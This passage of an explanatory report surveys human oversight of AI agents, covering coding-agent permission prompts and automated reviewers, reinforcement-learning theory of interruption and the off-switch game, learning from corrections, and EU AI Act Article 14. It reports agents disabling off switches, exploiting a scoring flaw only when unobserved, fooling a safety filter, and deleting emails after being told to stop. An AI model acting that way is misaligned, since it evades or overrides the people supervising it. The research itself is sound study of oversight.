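| They wanted to take the next step themselves: 7% | To request missing passwords or access: 12% |
| To change the requirements: 5% | To get approval before acting: 11% |

The most common reason programmers interrupt an agent often involves private information, some of which the agent can get by asking. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

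An independent survey of 203 developers found similar reasons for intervening. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) reports that 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Programmers therefore seem to intervene mostly to get the right work done, and a programmer who is good at this may still be poor at spotting danger.

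In the same survey, 57% said they watched the agent while it worked and intervened when needed. But the 17 experienced developers interviewed in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) rarely did. Most worked at one large technology company and gave agents small tasks, which the agents finished quickly, so it was easier to check the result afterwards. Some also found it hard to correct an agent partway through. One would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

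Programmers can also override the agent after it has finished by discarding its code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 sessions, in which 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved versions. The agent may have replaced some of the other code.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier that year, had put the figure at 93%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

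Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that people approve without reading. Cursor, another company that makes a coding agent, uses software to review actions that its other safeguards do not cover. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the product, report that this software blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. A reviewer who never got tired might therefore also approve nearly everything.

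Plans are easier to judge because they are written in ordinary language and the programmer can compare them with the original request. A programmer who rejects a plan may only be asking for changes. The agent may not follow an approved plan, but Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers reviewing an agent's work often treated the plan as a faithful account of what it had done.

Surveys give better evidence that people skip reading permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

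Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not reliably take the same care with its commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who did not know of one). This gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

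Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still saw.

### Replacing the reviewer with an automated check

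In Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, a separate model, rather than the programmer, reviews risky actions. As Anthropic first described it, actions such as reading files and editing code within the project go ahead without review. For most other actions, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it should block. The model first makes a quick check that errs towards blocking, then looks more carefully at any action the check flagged. A vague request to clean up old branches, for example, does not authorise the agent to delete copies of the code on a shared server.

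Adding the second check greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the first check alone missed 6.6%, and the full process missed 17%, or about nine. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, human review resumes.

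Before making auto mode the default for many subscribers in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

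The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89.0%). The check stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

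If either the testers or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The testers also stopped a smaller share of the commands that the check missed (6 of 116, or 5%) than of those it caught (137 of 937, or 15%). Perhaps some commands looked harmless, which made them hard for both to detect.

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a person spends five seconds reviewing each command. At the testers' rate, someone would have to review about 175,000 commands to stop one dangerous command that the check had missed. That would take more than 240 hours.

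Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's performance did not change. This pattern fits alert fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If people who approved quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, differences between testers could explain part of the drop.

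The result may not apply to programmers at work. The testers were not working on their own code, and they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment. People protecting their own projects might pay more attention and would know which files mattered, but they might also be busier. Anthropic published the test in the same article that announced the new default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in this test, although its earlier figure of 0.4% suggests there would have been few.

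Evidence from real sessions is consistent with this, but weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model judged the harm.

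The automated check still makes mistakes. Software developer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that when it was unclear how much the user had authorised, auto mode missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported.

Cursor and OpenAI have introduced similar automated reviewers. At Cursor, about 7% of chats with automated review lead to at least one interruption for the user. Gomes and McPeak say that some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Because one figure counts chats and the other counts actions, they do not show how much interruptions fell, and neither measures how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses. OpenAI tested how convenient its reviewer was by checking how often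 it accepted actions that users had approved. Agreement with users suggests that the reviewer will rarely get in their way, but it does not show that the reviewer was right if users approved the actions without reading them.

### Whether better design could repair human review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) offer a different diagnosis in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which also appeared in August: "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper discusses approval fatigue but does not respond directly to Anthropic's test. They argue that agents produce information faster than people can review it, and that users must judge the agent's safety while trying to get a job done. Repeated approvals encourage quick, automatic decisions. People who rely on automation also lose the skills they need to supervise it, as Bainbridge said of plant operators.

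If they are right, a low detection rate partly reflects the conditions in which people review. Mitchell and colleagues propose several changes:

- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions as a whole.
- The agent stops for explicit verification before consequential steps and may offer alternatives.
- Employers plant known errors in the agent's work. A reviewer who misses one takes a break, changes tasks or gets more training.
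- Reviewers take regular breaks and sometimes do the work without AI. Someone who benefits from approving the agent's work does not review it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records would not be enough, because explanations can be wrong and tired people may not read them. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder. Their paper draws on earlier research but does not test whether these changes would help people catch dangerous commands.

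In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each approved or rejected 12 requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
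| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last prompt showed the user's instruction and, below it, a statement that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The person had to notice the conflict themselves. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better improved results by about another 8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening.

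Even with the best approval prompt, users approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long to answer it as the simplest one. Answering 100 such prompts a day would take about 55 minutes. Better prompts are therefore practical only if they are rare, which is also a reason to let software handle routine actions.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people without software jobs could do much better than Anthropic's testers. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They may have been happy with some of the ones they allowed, since 88% let the assistant phone the airport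 to confirm a flight.

Other participants first set general rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant proposed. A third group used an automated reviewer that allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not noticeably improve people's judgement.

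These results probably differ from Anthropic's partly because bad requests were more common. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and 7 of 18 in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw only one in a session. People who have just rejected a request have a reason to keep reading the next ones. Yan's prompts also described the actions in plain language. The better results may therefore not carry over to a programmer who sees hundreds of harmless commands between dangerous ones.

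Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. This conclusion is in the company's interest, but its test and the surveys support it for routine commands. For important changes to systems already in use, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. This advice makes sense if people pay more attention when requests are rare and the stakes are obvious. The August test did not examine whether they do.

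### When people stopped an agent

Programmers sometimes catch an agent doing something it should not. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive, which normally holds the operating system. The practitioner questions such requests and, if a deletion is justified, prefers to do it by hand. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which a user asked an agent to update a README file, a project's introductory document. The agent started running installation commands instead, and the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

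Some of the 52 unauthorised actions that Anthropic used to test auto mode came from sessions in which an employee had refused permission. Anthropic does not say how many, or whether the automated check would have caught them. These refusals show that human review can work, but not how often it does, because nobody records every dangerous command that someone approved.

A person can also notice the problem and still fail to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text, which the model could fail to follow. A permission prompt is more reliable when the surrounding software blocks the action until the person answers.

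Even then, it may be unclear what a refusal covers. The practitioner who described the C drive request had also refused several requests from another agent while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. A programmer who refuses a request often wants the agent to find another way to finish the task, but sometimes objects to the goal itself. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out an entire approach. A programmer could then stop an agent from opening a password file, or forbid it from doing anything that requires the password.

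## What a learning system learns when people override it

When a programmer refuses to let an AI agent run a command, the refusal affects that session. If developers later train the agent on records of such sessions, the refusal can also change how the agent behaves in the future. The agent may learn what its supervisor wanted, but some training methods teach it to ignore the supervisor, and others teach it to avoid supervision.

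Much of the research on this problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent is in some situation, called a state. It takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Many algorithms do this by estimating the value of each action, which is its immediate reward plus the rewards that should follow. A delivery robot might learn that turning left at a junction is valuable because it leads to the customer's door, even though the turn itself earns no reward.

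### When someone replaces the agent's action

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent always carries out the action its policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process keeps the states, actions and rewards of the standard model and adds one function:

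P(a | π, s)

This function gives the probability that an agent with policy π carries out action a in state s. Without interference, it equals the probability that the policy chooses a, but a supervisor who interferes may change which action is executed. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation before letting it act. It covers unintended changes too, such as those caused by a damaged motor.

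In a made-up example, an agent chooses between two routes. A detour gives a reward of 8. On the supervised route, the agent proposes an action worth 10, but half the time the supervisor replaces it with one worth 4. The supervised route therefore averages 7, so the detour is the better choice for an agent whose only goal is to maximize reward.

Whether the agent learns this depends on how its algorithm values the step onto the supervised route. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, calculates

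value of a step = reward now + value of the best next action

The best next action is worth 10, so Q-learning values the supervised route at 10 and the agent takes it. The agent learns from the replacements that the other action is worth 4. But the formula uses the value of the best next action even when the agent might be prevented from taking it, so the route's value doesn't reflect the risk of an override.

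Sarsa, another common algorithm, uses the value of the agent's actual next action instead of the best one. When a supervisor can interfere, the "next action" could be either the one the agent proposed or the one it carried out, so Langlois and Everitt analysed both versions. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy and converges to a value of 10 for the route. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent carried out and converges to 7.

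Some methods maximize reward directly. Evolution strategies, for example, try many slightly different policies and favour those that earn the most, without estimating the value of single actions. They end up with the detour because its reward of 8 is higher than the average of 7.

| Method | Value of the supervised route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Supervised |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | Supervised |
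| Empirical Sarsa | 7 | Detour |
| Direct reward maximization | 7 | Detour |

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever modified the agent's actions. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications to later actions but not to the current one, and on some problems it never settles on a policy. Direct reward maximization accounts for modifications to both.

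An experiment with a simulated supervisor shows why it matters whether an agent accounts for modifications to its current action. The agent chose whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and whether to do it honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. The reward for honest work was 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting the flaw added 1 in either setting. If the agent chose reality, the supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a penalty of 3.

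Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw in reality, and the supervisor kept aborting the task. Empirical Sarsa switched to the simulation and received a reward of 1. The evolution strategy found a policy that exploited the flaw in reality but not in the simulation, and received a reward of 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and it learned the same policy every time. They consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their repeated attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. They also cite an earlier case in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

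Ignoring modifications has drawbacks, though. In another test, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa picked it up because they ignored the random actions, just as they ignored the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky, but in a separate test they learned to disable an off switch. A Q-learning agent also never learns that the supervisor objects to the action it proposes, so it will keep proposing that action and will carry it out if the supervisor leaves.

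### Safe interruptibility

The result for Q-learning extends *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), a study of interruptions, in which a person temporarily makes the agent follow a different policy, such as standing still. In the paper's example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch off the robot and bring it in. So attempts to carry a box earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort. The owner only meant to keep the robot dry and still wants it to carry boxes.

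Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa does not. A small change gives Sarsa the property and makes the algorithm essentially the same as virtual Sarsa. They also proved that even a theoretical agent that can learn any predictable environment a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible. This result counters the worry that a sufficiently capable learner must resist being switched off. They left open whether the property extends easily to methods that search directly for a good policy. Langlois and Everitt's experiments with an evolution strategy suggest that it does not.

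*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this idea. An agent walks through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of getting stuck until the end of the run, but it can prevent this by first taking a longer path to press a button. A safely interruptible agent should not press the button. Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between algorithms to whether they learn about the policy they are following, as Sarsa does, or can learn about a different one, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt showed that this explanation is wrong, because virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still leaves the off switch alone. The difference depends on whether the calculation uses the proposed next action or the executed one.

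The proofs also require the agent to gain enough experience. If a supervisor always blocks an action in some state, the agent never learns that action's value there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail during training and make these failures rarer over time. This is hard to accept when the interruption is meant to prevent a crash.

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, looked for restrictions that still let a learning system find the best policy. In one example, a robot on a grid is not allowed to move right twice in a row. It can still find the best policy because it can try moving right from every square, as long as it reaches some of them by another path. If the robot is instead allowed to move right only after moving up twice, it can never try moving right from the lowest two rows and may miss the best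 policy. Chen's method can check in advance whether a restriction keeps the best policy within reach, but only if the environment is fully known and deterministic.

### Crediting the wrong action

The results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent learns from the executed action. Suppose a company's log records only the agent's proposed action and the reward that followed. Over 100 trips on the supervised route in the example above, the proposed action earns 10 on 50 trips, and the supervisor's replacement earns 4 on the other 50. An agent learning from this log attributes all 100 rewards to the proposed action. Even with Q-learning, it then values the supervised route at 7, the average, and takes the detour.

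With such a log, an override appears as a bad outcome that sometimes follows the proposed action by chance. Langlois and Everitt point out that this can be useful, since Q-learning would have learned to avoid the whisky if the test had recorded the action before the random change. Developers may therefore want to credit the result to the proposed action when the change comes from a fault the agent should avoid, but not when it comes from a supervisor the agent should leave alone.

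The same bookkeeping can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose an automated car often proposes to overtake into oncoming traffic, and the test driver always brakes instead. If the log records the outcome as the result of the car's proposal, it shows hundreds of attempts to overtake and no collisions. Software trained on this log could rate the manoeuvre as harmless and would cause a crash the first time nobody braked. Developers can avoid this mistake by logging both the proposed and the executed action, along with who chose the executed one. They can then decide later how to use the data.

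### The off-switch game

A Q-learning agent doesn't tamper with its off switch because its calculations ignore the possibility of interruption. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when an agent would have a positive reason to leave the switch working.

In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's aim is to achieve as much as possible for the person, but it does not know U. Acting at once is therefore worth the average of U over all the values the robot considers possible. A person who never makes mistakes will allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth

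average of max(U, 0)

The value of letting the person decide whether to switch the robot off is never less than the value of the robot acting at once or switching itself off. It is strictly greater whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information about the action's value to the person, which the robot can get only if it leaves the switch working.

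Human error weakens the argument. In a made-up example, an action is worth either 10 or −10, and the table shows the robot's expected value from acting and from waiting.

| | Robot is 60% sure the action is good | Robot is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2 | 9 |
| Waits, and the person never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Waits, and the person errs 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |

The less certain robot does better to wait whether its supervisor is perfect or errs 10% of the time. The more certain robot should wait for the perfect supervisor but bypass the one who errs. With these payoffs, waiting is worthwhile only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be.

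Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general condition for people who err mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and r measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the person's judgement is better. Their example of the opposite extreme is an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has no uncertainty about its task and the toddler has no idea what the car should do, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible.

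Designers cannot solve the problem just by making robots very uncertain about what people want. A robot that is too uncertain is of little use, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The model also covers only a single decision, in which the person is the robot's only source of information about U. With other sources, the robot might gain by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding for itself. Above all, the argument applies only to a machine that already aims to serve the person, which is difficult to build.

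The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption and found that a robot may then be right to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

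| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking, since old code can do little harm, and asks only about modern code. This raises the average payoff to 1.75.

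Telling the user which code it has would be better still. The user could then approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that if one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make every decision. But in some of their examples, giving the person more information or allowing limited communication makes it optimal for the machine to defer less often. Permission prompts for coding agents resemble this game, since a programmer who sees only "python script.py" lacks information that the agent has.

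### Learning from corrections

A person who takes control of a robot also demonstrates what to do instead. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a robot to copy recordings of people performing the task. But a small mistake can take the robot into a situation that no recording covers, where it is likely to make another. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the loss.

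DAgger, a method from 2011, makes this growth linear. The robot attempts the task with its current policy, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. Developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the robot and repeat the process. The training data then covers situations that result from the robot's own mistakes, which an expert's demonstrations would rarely include.

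But giving advice about every step is tedious, and hard to do without feeling how the robot responds. In HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant of DAgger, the person watches and takes over only when they think it necessary, and the robot learns to copy what the person does while in control.

Other methods use takeovers differently. RLIF, from 2024, treats a takeover as a sign of disapproval and gives the robot a negative reward for the steps just before it. A method published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, which Teegavarapu and colleagues call HIL, adds the person's actions to the experience from which a reinforcement learning algorithm learns. Success at the task then determines the value of those actions. This protects the robot from bad corrections better than copying does, because a robot that copies overrides learns what people do, whether or not they were right. Alibaba's packing software likewise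 learned to predict its workers' overrides without evaluating whether they were correct.

### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues measured the quality of corrections directly. Eight people familiar with operating robots each supervised a simulated robot arm on a screen while it learned three tasks, and could take over with a hand-held controller. The study recorded about 2,000 attempts, including some 40,000 steps under human control. To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate policy to a high standard on each task and used it to estimate how quickly each action would lead to success.

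The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The researchers estimated that the average action during a takeover implied a path to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it was when the person stepped in.

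This comparison may make people look worse than they were. A person usually takes over when the robot is in difficulty, whereas a demonstration begins from a normal starting position. People also sometimes switched to a different approach from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right, which can take extra time at first but still work. The controller also allowed only simplified movements. Even if people did somewhat better than the figures suggest, the results undermine methods that treat every correction as the right answer.

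The Q-OIL method treats a correction as a hint about what to try. It gives the robot a small bonus for steps taken under human control, which encourages it to explore similar actions. The bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer, and the reward for completing the task then determines which actions the robot keeps using.

Adding such a bonus carelessly could teach the robot to get into trouble so that someone would rescue it. Reinforcement learning passes value backwards from later steps to earlier ones, so the bonus would also make the mistake before the takeover look valuable. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices, and the other counts only success at the task and passes value backwards. When the researchers merged the two, performance fell as they increased the bonus.

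Q-OIL was also tested on real robots, including a two-armed robot that already had a general-purpose policy. Trained with Q-OIL, it put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never completed the task. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10. In both tasks, people were in control for a smaller share of the training with Q-OIL. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were few attempts and the single-arm experiments relied on one supervisor. But simulations support the explanation. When the corrections came from a perfect expert, copying them worked about as well as Q-OIL, and Q-OIL's advantage was greatest when the corrections were poor.

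### What silence teaches

During most of a robot's training, the supervisor does not intervene. A developer could treat the lack of intervention as approval and train the robot to repeat what it did at those times. This would provide far more data than the corrections alone, but it assumes that people step in whenever an action is bad.

Participants in the Q-OIL study tended to take over when the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps. The robot's individual actions were about as good at those moments, relative to the best available action, as at other times. People seem to wait until they are convinced that the robot is stuck, so neither a takeover nor the absence of one is strong evidence about the quality of the robot's current action.

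Even a robot's lack of progress predicted takeovers poorly. A model based on it identified 61% of the moments when people took over, but only 17.5% of the takeovers the model predicted happened. People often let a stalled robot continue, perhaps because they expected it to recover or had not yet noticed the problem.

How much a system can learn from a supervisor's silence also depends on whether the supervisor is paying attention. Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are bad and the supervisor never stops a good one. If the supervisor stops 80% of the bad actions, only about 2% of the actions that go ahead are bad, so silence is useful evidence that an action is good. If the supervisor stops only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, almost 9% of the actions that go ahead are bad. An agent trained to treat this supervisor's silence as approval would learn that about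 86% of its bad actions were fine.

Developers can learn more from the absence of an override if they also record whether anyone was watching. A camera can show whether a test driver was looking at the road, and software can record how long a permission request stayed open before someone approved it. These records cannot prove that the person understood what they saw, but developers can use them to find cases in which the person almost certainly did not.

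### Predictions that people prevent from coming true

Overrides and interventions also change the outcomes a system learns from. With selective labels, the outcome of the decision not taken is missing. A related problem is that people can change a recorded outcome by acting on the prediction.

In a made-up example, a hospital's software warns staff about patients whose risk of serious deterioration exceeds 20%. It identifies 100 patients with a risk of 40%. Staff treat all of them, the treatment prevents 30 of the 40 expected cases, and 10 patients deteriorate. An auditor who compares the prediction with the outcome will conclude that the software overestimated the risk by a factor of four. If engineers retrain it on these records, it will learn to predict a risk of 10% for such patients, which is below the threshold for a warning. Staff will then give the next 100 such patients no extra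 treatment, and 40 of them will deteriorate.

Training only on patients whose warnings staff dismissed would not reliably solve this problem, even though nobody changed those outcomes. Competent staff mostly dismiss warnings about patients who are not in danger, and the better their judgement, the more misleading this sample becomes. The software would again learn that its warnings are exaggerated.

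A more reliable approach is to record the treatment as well as the outcome and estimate what would have happened without treatment. This works only if the records include the reasons staff treated some patients and not others. An experiment can avoid this problem. When Penda Health tested its AI tool in Nairobi, it also ran the tool for clinicians who could not see its warnings, so its records include visits that no warning had influenced. Hospitals cannot ethically withhold warnings they already know to be effective, so the best time to collect such data is before a system goes into general use.

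### Why a supervisor may never learn that the machine is better

People who supervise a machine also see only some of the outcomes they could learn from. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a supervisor who uses a machine's advice to decide whether each patient in a long series needs a biopsy. The supervisor does not know whether the machine is better or worse than they are, and updates their estimate whenever they find out whether its advice was right. They find this out only when they order a biopsy, so they learn nothing about the machine from the patients they send home.

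Suppose a better machine correctly classifies 90% of patients who need a biopsy and 90% of those who do not, while a worse one correctly classifies 80% of each group. Each time the machine correctly recommends a biopsy, the supervisor's odds that it is the better one rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Each time it recommends an unnecessary biopsy, those odds halve (0.1 / 0.2), so it takes about six correct biopsy recommendations to make up for one false alarm.

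The table shows what a supervisor who follows the machine's advice would see in 1,000 patients.

| | Better machine, 10% of patients need a biopsy | Worse machine, 70% of patients need a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations of a biopsy | 90 | 560 |
| False alarms | 90 | 60 |
| Correct recommendations per false alarm | 1 | 9.3 |
| Supervisor's trust | Falls | Rises |

The supervisor loses trust in the better machine because the condition is rare. They see its false alarms, but they never see proof that it correctly spared 810 patients a biopsy. Eventually they start to overrule the machine and rely on their own judgement. They then order some biopsies that the machine advised against, and many of the results prove the machine right. The supervisor regains trust and follows the machine again, until its false alarms reduce that trust once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan proved that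 this cycle never ends when cases needing action are rare enough.

When such cases are common, the supervisor may accept a worse machine. Most of its biopsy recommendations are correct, simply because most patients need a biopsy. It also sends home 140 of the 700 patients who need one, but the supervisor doesn't discover these mistakes. Chance determines whether the supervisor ends up trusting this machine for good or rejecting it.

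Persistent overriding need not come from algorithm aversion, according to ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan work. The supervisor in the model has no prejudice against machines and responds only to the cases they can check. Experienced professionals could also keep overriding, since seeing more cases of the same kind does not help.

The model is purely theoretical, and its result depends on the supervisor drawing no conclusions from patients they send home. In the example with the rare condition, the better machine would recommend a biopsy for 180 of 1,000 patients and the worse one for 260. A supervisor who knew these figures and kept count could tell the machines apart without further tests. Real supervisors rarely know a machine's error rates in advance, but a hospital could follow up a random sample of the patients who went home without a biopsy, using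 later scans or medical records, and count how many had needed one.

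## The European Union's requirement of human oversight

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will soon require employers, banks and hospitals that use AI systems it classes as high-risk to put someone in a position to override them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples of these systems, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

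### What Article 14 requires

The law distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14*, as the text stood in July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The second defines the purpose as preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. The third requires safeguards to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

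The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the system's output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

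Point (b) names a psychological tendency, which is unusual for a law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) interprets "automation bias" in the Act as too much trust in the system's output. But awareness is a weak protection, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Point (d) covers decisions that have already taken effect, since an overseer can "reverse" them. The Act therefore does not generally require approval before action, and supervision with a veto could also comply. The "safe state" in point (e) matters because stopping can be dangerous. For example, an insulin pump that stops may harm the patient.

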